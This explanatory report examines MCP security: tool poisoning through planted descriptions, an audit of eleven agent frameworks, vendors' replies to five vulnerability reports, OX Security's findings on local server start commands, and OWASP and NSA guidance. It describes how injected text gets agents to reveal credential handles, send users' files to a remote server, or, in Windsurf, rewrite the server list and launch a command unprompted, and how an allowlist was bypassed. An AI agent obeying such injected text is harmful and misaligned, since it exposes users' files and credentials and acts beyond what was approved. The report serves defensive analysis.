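Kale (2026), who builds agent systems, interprets the revision in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* as moving enforcement from the protocol to developers and endpoints, the machines and programs at either end of a connection. Kale is particularly concerned about handles. A handle is part of the conversation, so injected text might get the agent to reveal one or to use one that the attacker supplied. A server that accepts a handle from anybody will accept a stolen one, but a server that follows the advice to check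 the caller should reject it.

This is one commentator's reading, and it describes only part of the change. The protocol didn't enforce consent or check descriptions before July either, so the revision doesn't change who is responsible for stopping tool poisoning. Kale also recommends inspecting every call at a gateway, a checkpoint on the network. The revision makes this easier because web requests must now include the tool's name in a header, which a gateway can read without opening the message. Akamai, which sells security products, concludes that the revision removes some risks, including the hijacking of protocol sessions, and creates others.

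The Model Context Protocol maintainers haven't settled how to treat a tool that changes after the user has approved it. Their Security Interest Group's job includes deciding whether such a change counts as a new version, a reason to ask the user again or a security incident. The group passes proposals to other groups and doesn't write the rules itself.

### Eleven frameworks without a deliberate check

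Shaikh and Montaruli traced tool descriptions through the code of eleven frameworks, and in most cases recorded the line where the text passes through unchecked. None of the frameworks checks the descriptions for commands, claims of authority, encoded text, web addresses or unusual length. They also have no settings that let developers allow only certain descriptions, limit their length or compare them with an earlier list.

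Three frameworks have features that could be mistaken for a defence against poisoned tool descriptions. Agno can prompt the user to confirm a tool call, but it doesn't check the description that led to the call. The sandbox in smolagents limits what code can do after the model has read the poisoned text. Pydantic AI checks that a tool's schema has the right structure, but it accepts any text as the description.

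A basic check would take little computation and add negligible delay. Comparing hashes and scanning for suspicious patterns don't need a language model, and the frameworks fetch the list at most once per session. Since one session never has two versions to compare, a framework would have to keep the hashes between sessions.

### Five rejected reports

They sent five reports to four organisations before publishing.

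| Recipient | Problem reported | Reason for rejecting the report |
|---|---|---|
| MCP development kit | A server can change its tools after approval | The agent program should review tool calls |
| LangChain | Tool text passes through without verification | The library should pass it on exactly as supplied |
| LangChain | Calls to MCP tools skip the check against the tool's schema | The library works as intended |
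| Microsoft, for AutoGen | A server can change a tool's schema | The attacker must already control the server, and AutoGen's documentation calls MCP servers trusted |
| deepset, for Haystack | Poisoned descriptions reach the model | Users should vet MCP servers like any other outside service |

Nobody fixed anything in response, though deepset promised clearer documentation. Shaikh and Montaruli conclude that no layer takes responsibility for agent security. The replies do disagree about who is responsible, but four organisations are a small sample. The replies cover only two of the eleven audited frameworks, LangChain and Haystack, because AutoGen is a separate project from AG2, which was audited. The study has no replies from the makers of the other nine.

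LangChain has a reasonable argument for leaving tool descriptions unchanged. An application may depend on their exact wording, and a library that silently rewrote them could break tools in ways that are hard to trace.

Even a framework that passes text along unchanged affects whether an attack succeeds, because it decides how to present the text to the model and what to do with the reply. smolagents' use of Python code probably raised its attack success rate, and Pydantic AI's ban on duplicate tool names lowered its own, though neither choice was made for security. LangChain could warn the developer about a suspicious or changed description without altering it.

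The second LangChain rejection is easier to defend. The MCP specification makes the server responsible for validating inputs, and a malicious server would have written the schema that LangChain checked them against. A check in LangChain would mainly help when a non-malicious server doesn't validate its inputs.

Microsoft replied, much as OpenAI did to NVIDIA about a planted instruction file, that the attacker already has the access that matters. This is fairly convincing for a server on the user's own machine, which can run code without a poisoned description. It is much less convincing for a remote server, whose publisher controls the server from the start but can't reach the user's files. A poisoned description may get the agent to send those files to the publisher.

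The maintainers of the MCP development kit point out that a warning sent by the attacker's own server is no protection. A malicious server can change its tools without sending one. Reviewing tool calls isn't enough either, because a redirected call to a trusted tool may look normal. The agent program also needs to check whether the tool definitions have changed.

deepset leaves the vetting to users, and that depends on somebody being able to see the text. A developer who builds an application probably can. For five of the frameworks, including LangChain, Shaikh and Montaruli's own test code combined the tool lists from two servers before registering them, and code at that point could also have inspected the descriptions. But each developer has to know about the problem and write the check, and people who use the finished application usually can't add one. The agent program seems the best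 place for the final check, and frameworks could make it easier by offering a standard point at which to run it.

### Servers started as local commands

OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers*, published in April 2026, examines the commands that start local MCP servers, not tool descriptions. OX found that the official development kits run whatever command the client's configuration contains, so anyone who can get text into that configuration can run programs on the machine.

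OX reached the configuration in several ways. Some AI applications let visitors enter server settings on a web page, sometimes without logging in. In the code editor Windsurf, injected text caused the agent to change the server list, and the new command ran without a click from the user. OX also submitted a test server to 11 MCP registries, and 9 accepted it, which suggests that relying on registries to check servers is risky.

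OX sells software that detects this pattern, and its headline numbers need careful interpretation. It counts more than 150 million downloads and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances, but only about 7,000 publicly accessible servers. Download counts don't measure how many machines an attacker could reach. The evidence for individual products is stronger because OX ran commands on six live platforms. Its list of vulnerabilities covers ten products. OX marks three as patched (LiteLLM, Bisheng and DocsGPT) without giving dates, six, including Windsurf, only as reported, and one, Upsonic, as having issued a warning.

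OX wanted Anthropic to make the development kits start only approved commands, or only servers described in a manifest, but Anthropic declined. According to flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, Anthropic called the design "a secure default", and LangChain replied that application authors must validate untrusted inputs. Google described the behaviour in Gemini CLI as a known issue with no fix planned soon, and Cursor replied that users have to accept changes to the server list.

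Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic had donated MCP to a Linux Foundation body in December 2025, a month before OX contacted the company. Model Context Protocol's current *Security Policy* states that a malicious local server can already run any code because the user started it, so the development kit doesn't try to protect the client from it. Anyone who wants to isolate the server has to do so separately.

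This is a good answer to whether a client can defend itself against a program it has chosen to run, but it doesn't fully address OX's main concern that a stranger may have chosen the program.

ARMO, another security vendor, defends the design by comparing it to editor tasks, Git hooks and package install scripts, which have also run commands from configuration files for years. Upsonic, an example from OX's own list, shows a weakness in OX's proposed remedy. Upsonic already had a list of allowed commands, but OX got around it by passing extra arguments to npx and npm, which developers commonly use to start MCP servers. Allowing tools like these lets through nearly anything they can download.

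Still, when so many products contain the same mistake, the default is probably too easy to misuse. The development kit could require developers to state that a command may come from outside. For web applications, the direct fix is to stop visitors from supplying commands.

### OWASP and the NSA

OWASP lists tool poisoning among the main MCP risks, as entry MCP03:2025. Shaikh and Montaruli trace two of their attack classes to that entry: injected text in parameter descriptions and manipulation of a tool's parameters. A developer who follows the entry therefore has to check a tool's parameters and their descriptions as well as its main description.

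The US National Security Agency (NSA) published guidance on MCP in May 2026. Its title refers to "security design considerations" for automation that uses AI. According to Kale, the agency warned in the guidance that adoption had outpaced the protocol's security model.

Neither document is binding by itself, because OWASP has no power over software companies and the NSA's considerations are advice. Shaikh and Montaruli argue that none of the parties currently has a market or regulatory incentive to invest in a defence. A large customer could create such an incentive by writing requirements into its contracts. A specific duty, such as asking for fresh approval whenever a tool definition changes, would be easier to enforce than a general promise to follow the guidance.
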